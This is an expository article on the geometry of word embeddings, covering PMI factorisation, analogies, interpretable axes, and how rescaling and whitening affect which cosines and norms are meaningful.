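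The result is exact only if the vectors have enough entries to reproduce the whole table, which in practice they never do. Levy and Goldberg used a Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words. With five random words per real pair, SGNS reached a value 39 percent away from the best possible one for vectors with 100 entries, and 7 percent away for vectors with 1,000. When the vectors have too few entries, SGNS fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg also wrote that they knew of no formal proof that SGNS gives similar words high dot products.

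### What survives the compression

The question is which features of the table remain when tens of thousands of numbers per word are reduced to a few hundred. Training does not find the closest least-squares approximation to the PMI table, as Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) show in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. On a standard list of word analogies, vectors from that approximation got 8.4 percent right and word2vec got 68.0 percent. The approximation does poorly because the PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity, and such pairs dominate the least-squares fit.

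Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec objective with a polynomial that is close to it when dot products are small. They also used one table instead of two, and weighted the word pairs so that frequent ones don't dominate. With these changes they could solve for the final vectors exactly. The vectors approximate a table $M^\star$ that behaves like PMI but stays finite. If words $i$ and $j$ occur together $r$ times as often as chance would have it, then

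$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{2(r - 1)}{r + 1}.$$

A pair that occurs together twice as often as expected by chance gets 0.67, close to its PMI of 0.69. A pair that never occurs together gets -2.

A table like this is a sum of patterns called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector $v_k$ assigns a number $v_k(i)$ to every word $i$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how much of the table it accounts for:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, v_k(i)\, v_k(j).$$

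Vectors with $d$ entries keep the $d$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The vector of word $i$ is

$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i), \dots, \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\big),$$

apart from a rotation of the whole space, which changes no length or angle. Training from small starting values picks up the patterns roughly one at a time, largest first, so stopping early has the same effect as using shorter vectors.

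Many of the large patterns are easy to recognise. Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 entries per vector, and listed the words closest to each pattern. The first list consists of personal names ("jones", "scott", "gary"). The second is about government ("government", "council", "national"), and the third is about location ("adjacent", "located", "built"). By the hundredth pattern, the list has no visible theme and includes "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak".

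Karkada and colleagues also calculated vectors directly from $M^\star$, without word2vec training. This took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and the vectors' accuracy on the analogies was 66.3 percent, nearly as high as word2vec's. This is good evidence that the angles between word2vec vectors mostly summarise co-occurrence counts. However, the theory doesn't cover the usual setup with two separate tables, and they did not compare it with GloVe. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account of models that learn by predicting the next token, in which concepts also emerge as the main components of the training statistics.

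### Analogies

The best-known way to interpret a direction is the word analogy. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" then has about the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four vectors roughly form a parallelogram.

SGNS is not trained on analogies, so their appearance in its vectors needs an explanation. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves that the analogy relationship follows, with explicit error terms, if the vectors factorise the PMI table. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the table itself from a simple model of language. In this model, every word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute independently raises or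 lowers the rate at which two words occur together.

Suppose that words of the same gender occur together 1.5 times as often as chance would have it, and words of different gender 0.5 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.8 and 0.2. Then "king" and "queen" occur together at $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ times the chance rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute makes its own separate contribution to the PMI. A vector that reproduces the sum needs one entry per attribute, plus a part that is the same for all words. The size of an attribute's entry is $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log(a/b)}$, where $a$ is the factor for words that share the attribute and $b$ the factor for words that differ in it. For royalty this is 1.05 and for gender 0.74:

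| | royalty | gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | -0.74 |
| queen | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| man | -1.05 | -0.74 |
| woman | -1.05 | 0.74 |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" is (1.05, 0.74), which is exactly the vector for "queen".

Real attributes are not independent, and most combinations of attributes have no word, but Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies in their model survive both random noise in the counts and the removal of 85 percent of the words. The model also explains an earlier experiment in which Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. In the model, the gender pattern comes from the whole vocabulary, so deleting the sentences that contain a few pairs hardly changes it.

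Analogy scores are weaker evidence for parallelograms than they look, because researchers such as Levy and Goldberg chose the best answer from the entire vocabulary except the three words in the question. Tal Linzen criticised this scoring in 2016, as did Anna Rogers and colleagues in 2017. Suppose "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 0.2), "king" at (3, 0) and "queen" at (3, 0.5). "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is (3, 0.2). The nearest word is "king", at a distance of 0.2, and "queen" is 0.3 away. Once the scorer rules out "king", "queen" wins and counts as correct, although the step from "man" to "woman" is less than half as long as the step from "king" to "queen". An answer that is a close neighbour of one of the question's words can therefore count as correct even when the four vectors form almost no parallelogram.

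Karkada and colleagues describe a related problem with counting only the nearest word. As vectors get more entries, "Japan" plus "Paris" minus "France" can be further from "Tokyo" and still count as correct, because the other words are further away too.

They therefore also looked at the steps directly. For each relation, such as the one between "going" and "went", they subtracted one word's vector from the other's in about 30 word pairs and measured how much the differences had in common. The differences looked like one shared direction plus random noise. Adding more patterns to the vectors first strengthened the shared direction relative to the noise, then weakened it. Relations with a stronger shared direction also had higher analogy scores. This supports the idea that many relations have a typical direction, but individual word pairs can depart from it considerably.

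### Why the months form a circle

The months of the year have an order and wrap around, so yes-or-no attributes can't describe them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the shape that the vectors of such words form. They found that how often two months occur together, relative to their frequencies, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. By this measure, January and March occur together about as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

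The symmetry determines the eigenvectors. If every row of a table is the row above it shifted by one place, and the last column wraps around to the first, then the table's eigenvectors are waves. The slowest waves go through one cycle per year and come as a pair, a cosine and a sine. Once we subtract the months' average vector, these two waves give month number $t$ the coordinates

$$\big(a\cos(30^\circ t),\; a\sin(30^\circ t)\big),$$

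where $a$ is the same for all months. These twelve points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. Within this plane, neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, months three apart have a cosine of 0, and months six apart have a cosine of -1. Faster waves, with two or more cycles per year, add smaller ripples in other dimensions. Words for years have an order but don't wrap around, and the same reasoning gives them an open curve instead of a circle.

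To test how much the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues deleted the values for all pairs of months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, then calculated vectors with 1,000 entries. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and words like "beach" do the reverse, so the time of year affects a large part of the table. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

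The circle of months needs at least two directions, so no single direction represents "time of year". The circle appears only after subtracting the average of the months' vectors, so it describes how the months differ from each other, not the direction of any one month's vector. The theory covers attributes that have two values or vary continuously, but not yet hierarchies, such as the one from "animal" to "dog" to "terrier".

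### Splitting a cosine into parts

A cosine is a single number, so it gives no hint of why two words are similar. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, split it into parts that people can read. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is their dot product, which is a sum with one term per axis:

$$\cos(w, w') = w_1 w'_1 + w_2 w'_2 + \dots + w_d w'_d.$$

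The terms mean little with the original axes, because training can produce the same space in any rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues choose better axes with independent component analysis (ICA). They whiten the vectors, rotate them so that the entries on different axes are as statistically independent as possible, and scale each vector to length 1. Most words then have large entries on only a few axes. The researchers name each axis after the words with the largest entries on it.

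With GloVe vectors of 300 entries, the cosine of "ultraviolet" and "light" after whitening is 0.485. These are the five largest terms:

| Axis | ultraviolet × light |
|---|---|
| spectrum | 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296 |
| chemistry | 0.265 × 0.114 = 0.030 |
| function words | 0.022 |
| boxing | 0.014 |
| police | 0.007 |

The spectrum axis alone supplies 61 percent of the cosine between "light" and "ultraviolet". The vector for "light" also has a large entry on the boxing axis (0.230), but the vector for "ultraviolet" does not, so that axis adds almost nothing to their similarity. Breaking the cosine down by axis therefore separates the sense of "light" that matters here from one that doesn't, which the cosine alone does not do.

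The five terms add up to 0.369, and the other 295 axes supply the remaining 0.116 in small amounts. To decide which terms to interpret, Yamagiwa and colleagues compare each one with what random entries would produce, and correct for testing 300 axes. Only spectrum and chemistry pass at the usual 5 percent level. Together they account for two thirds of the cosine. The other third comes from terms that, by this test, could be due to chance.

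Any other rotation of the whitened vectors would give the same cosine. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried the axes from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the original vectors vary along them. The terms again summed to 0.485, but none stood out, and the researchers could not interpret the axes they looked at, such as the 50th and the 100th. This fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that the first few principal components are readable and the late ones are not. So the readable explanation depends on which axes are chosen.

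There is some evidence that the choice of axes isn't arbitrary. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to GloVe and to four neural language models, including BERT and GPT-2, then matched the resulting axes. More than 100 axes had a common meaning in all five, whereas principal components did not agree in this way.

### Measuring along an axis

ICA finds its axes in the vectors and leaves people to name them afterwards. Semantic projection works the other way round, starting with a concept such as size. To build a size axis, one can average the vectors for "large" and "huge" and subtract the average of the vectors for "small" and "tiny". Call the result $a$. The position of a word vector $w$ on the axis is

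$$\frac{w \cdot a}{|a|}.$$

If $a$ is (0.8, 0.6), a word at (3, 1) gets a score of 3.0 and a word at (-1, 2) gets 0.4. A word can score high for size and low for danger, which a single cosine between two words can't express. Gabriel Grand and colleagues reported in 2022 that such projections recover people's judgements of object features. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, gives size, danger and wetness as examples.

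Plisiecki fits the axes to human ratings instead of choosing a few words for each end. The ratings cover 13,915 English words on three scales: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much control it suggests). For each scale, he looked for the direction in GloVe space along which the words' positions best matched their ratings. The correlations were 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. These may be too high because he measured them on the same words he used to find the directions, but the bias should be small, since he fitted at most 80 numbers per scale to thousands of words.

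A correlation of 0.73 means that the axis accounts for a little over half of the variation in the ratings, which is a lot for a single direction through vectors that no one trained on ratings. But a direction that tracks a concept may not capture everything the vectors contain about it, as Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed for gender in 2019. Some researchers had tried to remove gender bias from word vectors by deleting the part of each vector that lies along a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg found that a simple classifier could still recover the words' gender associations from what was left, because words with similar associations stayed close to each other. This is unsurprising under the co-occurrence theory, because if gender affects how a word occurs with much of the vocabulary, it can leave traces in many of the patterns that make up the vector.

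Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, examines yes-or-no properties, such as being an animal, in GloVe and word2vec vectors. For most of the properties tested, some weighted sum of a vector's entries is above a threshold for every word with the property and below it for every word without it. No property had a weighted sum that equaled exactly 1 for the words with the property and 0 for the rest. Such a sum could be used directly in logical formulas. The threshold test is easy to pass when there are few words compared with the number of entries in each vector, because some weighted sum can then separate almost any group of words from the rest, even a meaningless group. Predicting the property for words that weren't used to choose the weights is a better test of whether a direction has captured a meaning, and Quigley treats that as a separate question.

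Social scientists use such axes to measure how a culture talks about class, gender or body weight. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) defends using word2vec-style vectors for this, mainly because they are transparent, even though newer models predict text far better. A researcher can build an axis from a list of words, apply it to new text and check what it measures by reading the words nearest to each end. The vectors a language model computes for words in context are richer, but they mix meaning with syntax, punctuation and position, and they differ from layer to layer.

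Plisiecki concedes that a single vector merges all of a word's senses, so its direction is partly an average of them. A few dominant directions can also distort every similarity, although removing them or whitening the vectors often helps. A word's nearest neighbours can change with the training algorithm and the language. He suggests resampling the data to test whether a particular measurement stays the same, which is more direct than checking whether the vectors as a whole are stable.

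Plisiecki's own results on personality show why such checks matter. In the paper on psychological constructs, he derived directions for the Big Five personality traits from the wording of 300 questionnaire items, 60 for each trait. The direction for agreeableness was not statistically significant. The direction for extraversion was significant, and its positive end had words such as "fun" and "playful". But its negative end, where one would expect words for shyness, had adverbs such as "efficiently" and "smoothly". He attributes these to the text the vectors were learned from rather than to introversion.

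## The case that lengths and angles are partly arbitrary

The SGNS training objective depends on word vectors and context vectors only through their dot products, $w \cdot c$. It does not include the length of a word vector or the angle between two word vectors, which are the quantities people later interpret. Sceptics point out that many pairs of word-vector and context-vector tables make exactly the same predictions, even though their lengths and angles can differ a great deal.

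### Same predictions, different geometry

Take any invertible matrix $A$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $A^{-1}$, can undo. Multiply every word vector by $A$ and every context vector by the inverse transpose, $A^{-\top}$. Every dot product between the two tables stays the same:

$$(Aw) \cdot (A^{-\top}c) = w^\top A^\top A^{-\top} c = w \cdot c.$$

Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If $A$ stretches the first axis threefold, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, -1), and their cosine rises to $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. The context vectors shrink by the same factor along that axis, so a context vector of (0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.2). Its dot products with the two words are 0.8 and 0.4 both before and after the change. Measured by cosine, the words have gone from unrelated to closely related, although no prediction has changed.

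Rescaling an axis can also change which of two words has the longer vector. The word vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) have lengths 2 and 1.5. If we double the second axis in the word table and halve it in the context table, they become (2, 0) and (0, 3). Anyone who takes length as a sign of informativeness would then reverse their ranking of the two words.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that the argument applies to word2vec, to GloVe and to latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises a table of word counts. The problem they describe is that any invertible matrix leaves the training objective unchanged, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave every cosine unchanged. For vectors with 300 entries, an invertible matrix has 90,000 free numbers. Rotations account for 44,850 of them and uniform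 scaling for one. The other 45,149 can alter cosines without altering any prediction.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that adding the same vector to every output vector also leaves a language model's predictions unchanged. The addition shifts every token's score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. For example, the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 0.96.

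Some of these changes can be made by adjusting a language model's weights. In many models, the last normalisation layer multiplies each entry of the hidden vector by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching entry of every output vector leaves all predictions unchanged, if the output table is separate from the input table. Adjusting the weights can't produce every $A$, because the network must be able to compute the transformed hidden vectors.

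### How far test scores can move

The freedom would hardly matter if most of these changes had little effect on cosines in practice. Carrington and colleagues tested this with two standard lists of word pairs that people have rated, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. They searched for the stretch of the 300 axes that made cosines agree best with the ratings. They also tried a constraint that makes the axes of the word table mutually perpendicular and equally long, which leaves only rotations free. The scores are rank correlations with the ratings:

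| Vectors and test | Original | With constraint | Best stretch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The last column overstates the achievable gain, because Carrington and colleagues chose the stretch on the same word pairs they used for scoring. On WordSim-353, they fitted 300 numbers to 353 pairs. They say that a practical method would need separate data, and that they only wanted to show that better-scoring solutions exist.

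They also applied 1,000 random stretches to the GloVe vectors. The scores varied widely, but the original vectors scored near the top of the range, so they don't look like a random pick from the equally good solutions. The comparison is slightly biased towards the original vectors, because some of the stretches multiply an axis by almost zero, which nearly deletes it. Still, the result suggests that something in training favours useful angles, even though angles are not part of the objective.

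Researchers who factorise count tables directly had been using this freedom for years without describing it that way. The standard factorisation gives each pattern in the table a weight, its singular value, which can go to the word vectors, the context vectors or partly to both. Researchers tuned this split to score well on word tests, but Carrington and colleagues point out that every split reproduces the table equally well. When they replaced the singular values with arbitrary weights such as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the test scores were about as good.

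### Two models of what people watch

The best-known version of the objection comes from research on recommendations. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models simple enough to solve exactly. The data are a table $X$ with one row per user and one column per item, such as a film. The model approximates it as

$$X \approx X P Q^\top,$$

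where $P$ and $Q$ are narrow tables with one row per item. An item's vector is its row of $Q$, and a user's vector is the sum of the rows of $P$ for the items that the user has consumed. The predicted interest of a user in an item is the dot product of their vectors, just as SGNS uses the dot product of a word and a context.

To avoid fitting noise, such models include a penalty on large numbers, called regularisation. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty:

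$$\text{Model 1:} \quad \min_{P,Q} \|X - XPQ^\top\|^2 + \lambda \|PQ^\top\|^2$$

$$\text{Model 2:} \quad \min_{P,Q} \|X - XPQ^\top\|^2 + \lambda \big(\|XP\|^2 + \|Q\|^2\big)$$

In Model 1, $P$ and $Q$ appear only as the product $PQ^\top$. Multiplying the columns of $P$ by any nonzero numbers and dividing the corresponding columns of $Q$ by the same numbers leaves this product unchanged, so the result is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues write the rescaled matrices as $PD$ and $QD^{-1}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix. The cosine between two items depends on $D$, which the data don't determine.

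The problem is most extreme when the vectors have as many entries as there are items. The solution of Model 1 is then

$$PQ^\top = V \, \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + \lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right) V^\top,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X$ and the columns of $V$ are the matching patterns across items. One permitted $D$ moves all the weights in the middle into $P$ and leaves $Q = V$. The rows of $V$ are at right angles to each other, so every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item and is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result". Another permitted $D$ moves all the weights into $Q$. The items then have different cosines, and the cosine between two users is simply the one between their rows of raw data, as if the model had learned nothing about them. All these versions recommend the same films.

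Model 2 does not have this problem, because its penalty applies to each table separately, so stretching one table and shrinking the other changes the total. Suppose that two numbers must have a product of 6. The sum of their squares is 37 for 6 and 1, 13 for 3 and 2, and reaches its minimum of 12 when both numbers are $\sqrt{6}$. In the same way, the penalty fixes how the two tables share each pattern. Only rotations remain free, and they don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

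Model 2's cosines can be more meaningful, but its predictions may be worse. The first penalty is equivalent to training on data with randomly deleted entries, and Steck and colleagues report that models trained with it often predict new data better than those trained with the second.

To see what happens with shorter vectors, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They assigned the items at random to five clusters, made some items much more popular than others, and gave each user preferences among the clusters. They then trained both models with 50 entries per vector and plotted the cosines between all the items. The plots for Model 1 differed greatly across three reasonable choices of $D$, and the plot for Model 2 was different again. Readers can compare each plot with the known clusters, but Steck and colleagues did not measure numerically how well each one recovered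 them.

They suggest three remedies:

- Train the model on cosines in the first place, so that the angles affect its predictions. CLIP, which scales every vector to length 1, works this way.
- Multiply the tables back together and compare the rows of $XPQ^\top$, which are a smoothed version of the original data.
- Correct for popularity before or during training, for example by standardising the columns of $X$ or by drawing popular items more often as negative examples, as word2vec does.

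The first two remove the arbitrary choice of $D$. The third doesn't by itself, because SGNS already draws frequent words more often and its objective is still unchanged by any invertible matrix. The third may improve the similarities for other reasons. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers often have different penalties, but they only analysed linear models.

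### What training settles

Ordinary SGNS has no penalty, so its objective resembles Model 1. In practice, though, training starts from small numbers and moves in small steps, so among the best solutions it tends to reach one in which the two tables are balanced.

In the simplest case, one word has a single entry $w$, one context has a single entry $c$, and the target is $wc = 6$. Each training step adds $\eta e c$ to $w$ and $\eta e w$ to $c$, where $e$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. This changes $w^2$ and $c^2$ by the same amount, $2\eta e w c$, apart from much smaller terms in $\eta^2$, so $w^2 - c^2$ hardly changes. If $w$ and $c$ start near zero, their sizes stay nearly equal and both end up near 2.45, although 6 and 1 would fit equally well.

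The same calculation works for whole tables. The sums $\sum ww^\top$ over all words and $\sum cc^\top$ over all contexts change by the same amount at each step, again apart from terms in $\eta^2$. If both start near zero, they remain roughly equal to each other. Call their common value $S$. A matrix $A$ can turn one balanced pair of tables into another only if

$$A S A^\top = A^{-\top} S A^{-1}.$$

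With $M = A^\top A$, this becomes $MSM = S$. If $S$ is invertible, $M$ must be the identity matrix, so $A$ must be a rotation or a reflection.

When $A^\top A$ is the identity, every norm and cosine stays the same, and only the individual entries change. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable such vectors are, explains that each training run produces a randomly oriented space, so directly comparing a word's vectors from two runs is meaningless. This problem does not affect comparisons between two words from the same run.

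The balance is only approximate, because the small terms can add up over a long training run. The argument also holds only if the step size is the same for both tables and every entry. Language models are usually trained with methods that adjust each entry's step size separately, which the calculation does not cover. A separate penalty on each table has a similar effect to balancing, and so does using a single table, as in the model behind Karkada and colleagues' closed-form solution.

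Balancing makes the geometry much less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the result measures meaning well. Carrington and colleagues' constraint also leaves only rotations free, and two reasonable constraints that each fix the angles can give different angles. Their constraint raised word2vec's score on SimLex-999 and lowered it on WordSim-353.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider a related reply, that training returns one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have. They accept this but argue that if a property differs between sets of weights that compute the same function, it belongs to the weights and the training procedure, not to the function. A more general claim requires showing that the property stays the same across training runs. This test is demanding, since the two OLMo models described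 earlier, which had different training data, matched only partly even after the best rotation.

### Measuring one table by the other

Instead of relying on training to fix the raw geometry, one can use a measure that no invertible matrix changes. The norm that Oyama and colleagues derived from information gain is of this kind. It weights the centred word vector, $\hat{w} = w - \bar{w}$, by the covariance $G$ of the context vectors. When the word vectors change to $Aw$, the context vectors change to $A^{-\top}c$ and their covariance becomes $A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$. The squared norm is then

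$$(A\hat{w})^\top (A^{-\top} G A^{-1}) (A\hat{w})$$

$$= \hat{w}^\top (A^\top A^{-\top})\, G\, (A^{-1} A)\, \hat{w} = \hat{w}^\top G \hat{w}.$$

If the earlier vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) are already centred and $G$ is the identity matrix, their squared norms are 4 and 2.25. Doubling the second axis turns the second vector into (0, 3) but cuts the variance of the contexts along that axis to a quarter, so the vector's weighted squared norm is still $9/4 = 2.25$. The cosine with the same weighting, $\hat{w}^\top G \hat{w}'$ divided by the two weighted norms, is also unchanged. This is essentially Steck and colleagues' second remedy, since it compares words by their dot products with all the contexts.

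The rescaling objection applies to part of the test by Oyama and colleagues. They found a close fit between information gain and raw squared norms, but stretching one axis of the word table a hundredfold could ruin that fit without changing any prediction. The close fit therefore depends on the particular solution that training reached. The objection does not affect their formula for the weighted norm.

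*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) measures the difference between two sets of word vectors by how much their predicted co-occurrence probabilities differ, averaged over all pairs of words. The difference is zero if an invertible matrix turns one set into the other, even when the two sets give different cosines for the same pair of words.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose a different inner product for the output vectors of language models, chosen to reflect how concepts relate to each other. An inner product is a rule for calculating dot products, and therefore lengths and angles. Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. Park and colleagues require the directions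 of causally separable concepts to be at right angles.

Checking this for every pair of concepts would be impossible, so they add an assumption. If we draw a word evenly from the vocabulary, learning its value on one concept should tell us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. For example, finding out that a word is French doesn't tell us much about whether it refers to a man. Under this assumption, one inner product that meets the requirement is

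$$\langle x, y \rangle_C = x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are differences between output vectors and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of all the output vectors. This is the same as whitening the table and taking ordinary dot products. An invertible matrix turns $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ into $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and the factors cancel as they did for $G$.

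The principle still doesn't determine a single inner product. For vectors with $d$ entries, it leaves $d$ numbers free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing their values.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests the idea on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as male to female and French to Spanish. For every concept except "thing to part", the differences between paired words lined up with a shared direction much better than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and most exceptions were between related concepts. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not.

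In another test, they changed the hidden vector after "Long live the". Adding enough of the male-to-female direction, converted with the causal inner product, made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". The same change hardly affected how likely "King" was relative to "king".

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that the right angles are mostly a product of whitening. After whitening, words for joy and sadness are nearly at right angles, although they are opposites and should have a negative cosine. The same happens with nonsense categories made of random objects, and even when random numbers replace the trained output table. Whitening pushes vectors toward right angles, and random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles anyway. With 2,048 entries, as in the Gemma model in that study, the cosine between two random vectors typically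 differs from 0 by only about 0.02. If there are at least as many entries as tokens, whitening can make all the tokens exactly perpendicular, the same result that Steck and colleagues found for films.

This weakens part of the LLaMA-2 evidence. The gender direction's effect on the choice between "King" and "king" is proportional to its causal inner product with the difference between the two words' vectors. If whitening makes that product small by default, the lack of an effect is unsurprising. The Wikipedia test is less open to this criticism because it multiplies an output direction by hidden vectors, which requires no choice of inner product. It supports the claim that the model has a direction for French versus Spanish, but not the claim that the causal inner product is the right way to measure angles.

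*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the method. It uses the same transformation to put output vectors and hidden vectors in one space, then looks for attributes of words in that space.

### Whitening by frequency

In the frequency-weighted whitening described earlier, Yokoi and colleagues subtract the average $\mu = \sum_w p(w)\,w$ from each vector, where $p(w)$ is a word's share of the text. They then calculate the covariance

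$$\Sigma_p = \sum_w p(w)(w - \mu)(w - \mu)^\top,$$

and multiply each centred vector by $\Sigma_p^{-1/2}$. In large English corpora, "the" is more than a million times as frequent as "isotropy", but the two words affect the average in standard whitening equally. Because most words in a vocabulary are rare, that average mainly reflects words like "scintillation" and "rubato".

In both versions, norms and cosines stay the same after any invertible change to the word table, so the rescaling argument gives no reason to prefer either one. The STS-B scores reported earlier are much higher with frequency weights. Even in the first step alone, subtracting the frequency-weighted average raised GloVe's score by 6 points, while subtracting the ordinary average lowered it by 1.

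Yokoi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT and RoBERTa, which produce a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Whitening the vectors for all the occurrences in a text automatically counts frequent words more often. This raised RoBERTa's score from 60.8 to 65.6, while whitening with the effect of frequency removed raised it to 61.3.

They also measured how evenly each set of vectors spreads over the available directions, weighting words by frequency. Across original and adjusted versions of GloVe, word2vec and fastText, more evenly spread sets had better STS-B scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Without the frequency weights, the correlation was -0.21. Ordinary cosines therefore seem to work best when the vectors are already close to whitened under frequency weighting.

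Unlike Yokoi and colleagues, Park and colleagues deliberately count every word in the vocabulary equally, because concepts that can vary separately may still occur together in actual text. For example, French texts might be more often about men. Weighting words by frequency would make the angles reflect such correlations. Yokoi and colleagues have no reason to exclude these correlations, since they want to represent text as people use it.

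Weighting by the context vectors can also disagree with both kinds of whitening. Suppose the word vectors and the context vectors each have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Weighting by the contexts gives the centred vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) squared norms of 4 and 1. Whitening divides by the variance of the word vectors, so it gives them squared norms of 1/4 and 1. The vector (1, 0) is therefore the longer of the two under context weighting and the shorter under whitening, and rescaling the tables changes neither result. Weighting by the contexts measures how much a word changes the predictions, while whitening measures how unusual its vector is compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

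### Which measures survive

Yao and colleagues classify common measures by which changes to the word vectors leave the measures unchanged. The table applies their approach to the measures discussed so far. Each column assumes a matching change to the context vectors.

| Measure | Any invertible matrix | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a word pair | same | same | same |
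| Norms and cosines after whitening or weighting by $G$ | same | same | same |
| Whether four words form a parallelogram | same | same | same |
| Raw cosines and nearest neighbours | can change | same | same |
| Raw norms and distances | can change | can change | same |
| Individual entries | can change | can change | can change |

Some of the earlier evidence for meaning in directions therefore still holds. "King", "queen", "man" and "woman" still form a parallelogram, although the nearest word to a predicted point may change. The circle of months may become an ellipse, but the months stay in order around it. The breakdown of the cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" doesn't change, because it starts with whitening. Word Rotator's Distance can change because it uses raw lengths and cosines.

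A word's score along an axis may change when the word vectors are transformed, depending on how the axis is chosen. If the axis is a difference between word vectors, such as "large" minus "small", the score is a dot product within one table and can change. If a researcher instead fits a weighted sum of the entries to people's ratings, the weights adjust to the new vectors and the scores stay the same. Yao and colleagues note that this no longer holds if the fitting includes the usual penalty on large weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related 2024 theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

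The arbitrary part of the geometry can affect what a system does. A language model weighs earlier tokens by comparing a "query" vector for the current token with stored "key" vectors for the earlier ones, and the keys affect its output only through their dot products with queries. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a 2025 method that saves memory by discarding some keys according to the cosines between them. Two versions of a model can have identical outputs but different cosines between their keys, so KeyDiff could discard the keys of different tokens in each. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well, but they object to using these cosines to explain why, since the model's computation doesn't determine them.

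## Whether length tells us more than word frequency does

The vector for "june" is long and the vector for "the" is short, but length might only reflect how often a word occurs. Common words tend to have varied neighbours, and training updates their vectors more often. If length only reflects frequency, we could estimate how informative a word is by counting its occurrences, without training any vectors.

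The close fit between squared norm and information gain doesn't settle whether length tells us more than frequency does. Frequency alone fitted the norms much less well, but rare words have a higher measured information gain partly because they are rare. If frequency distorts both squared norm and information gain, they could agree because of that distortion.

### A theory in which frequent words have long vectors

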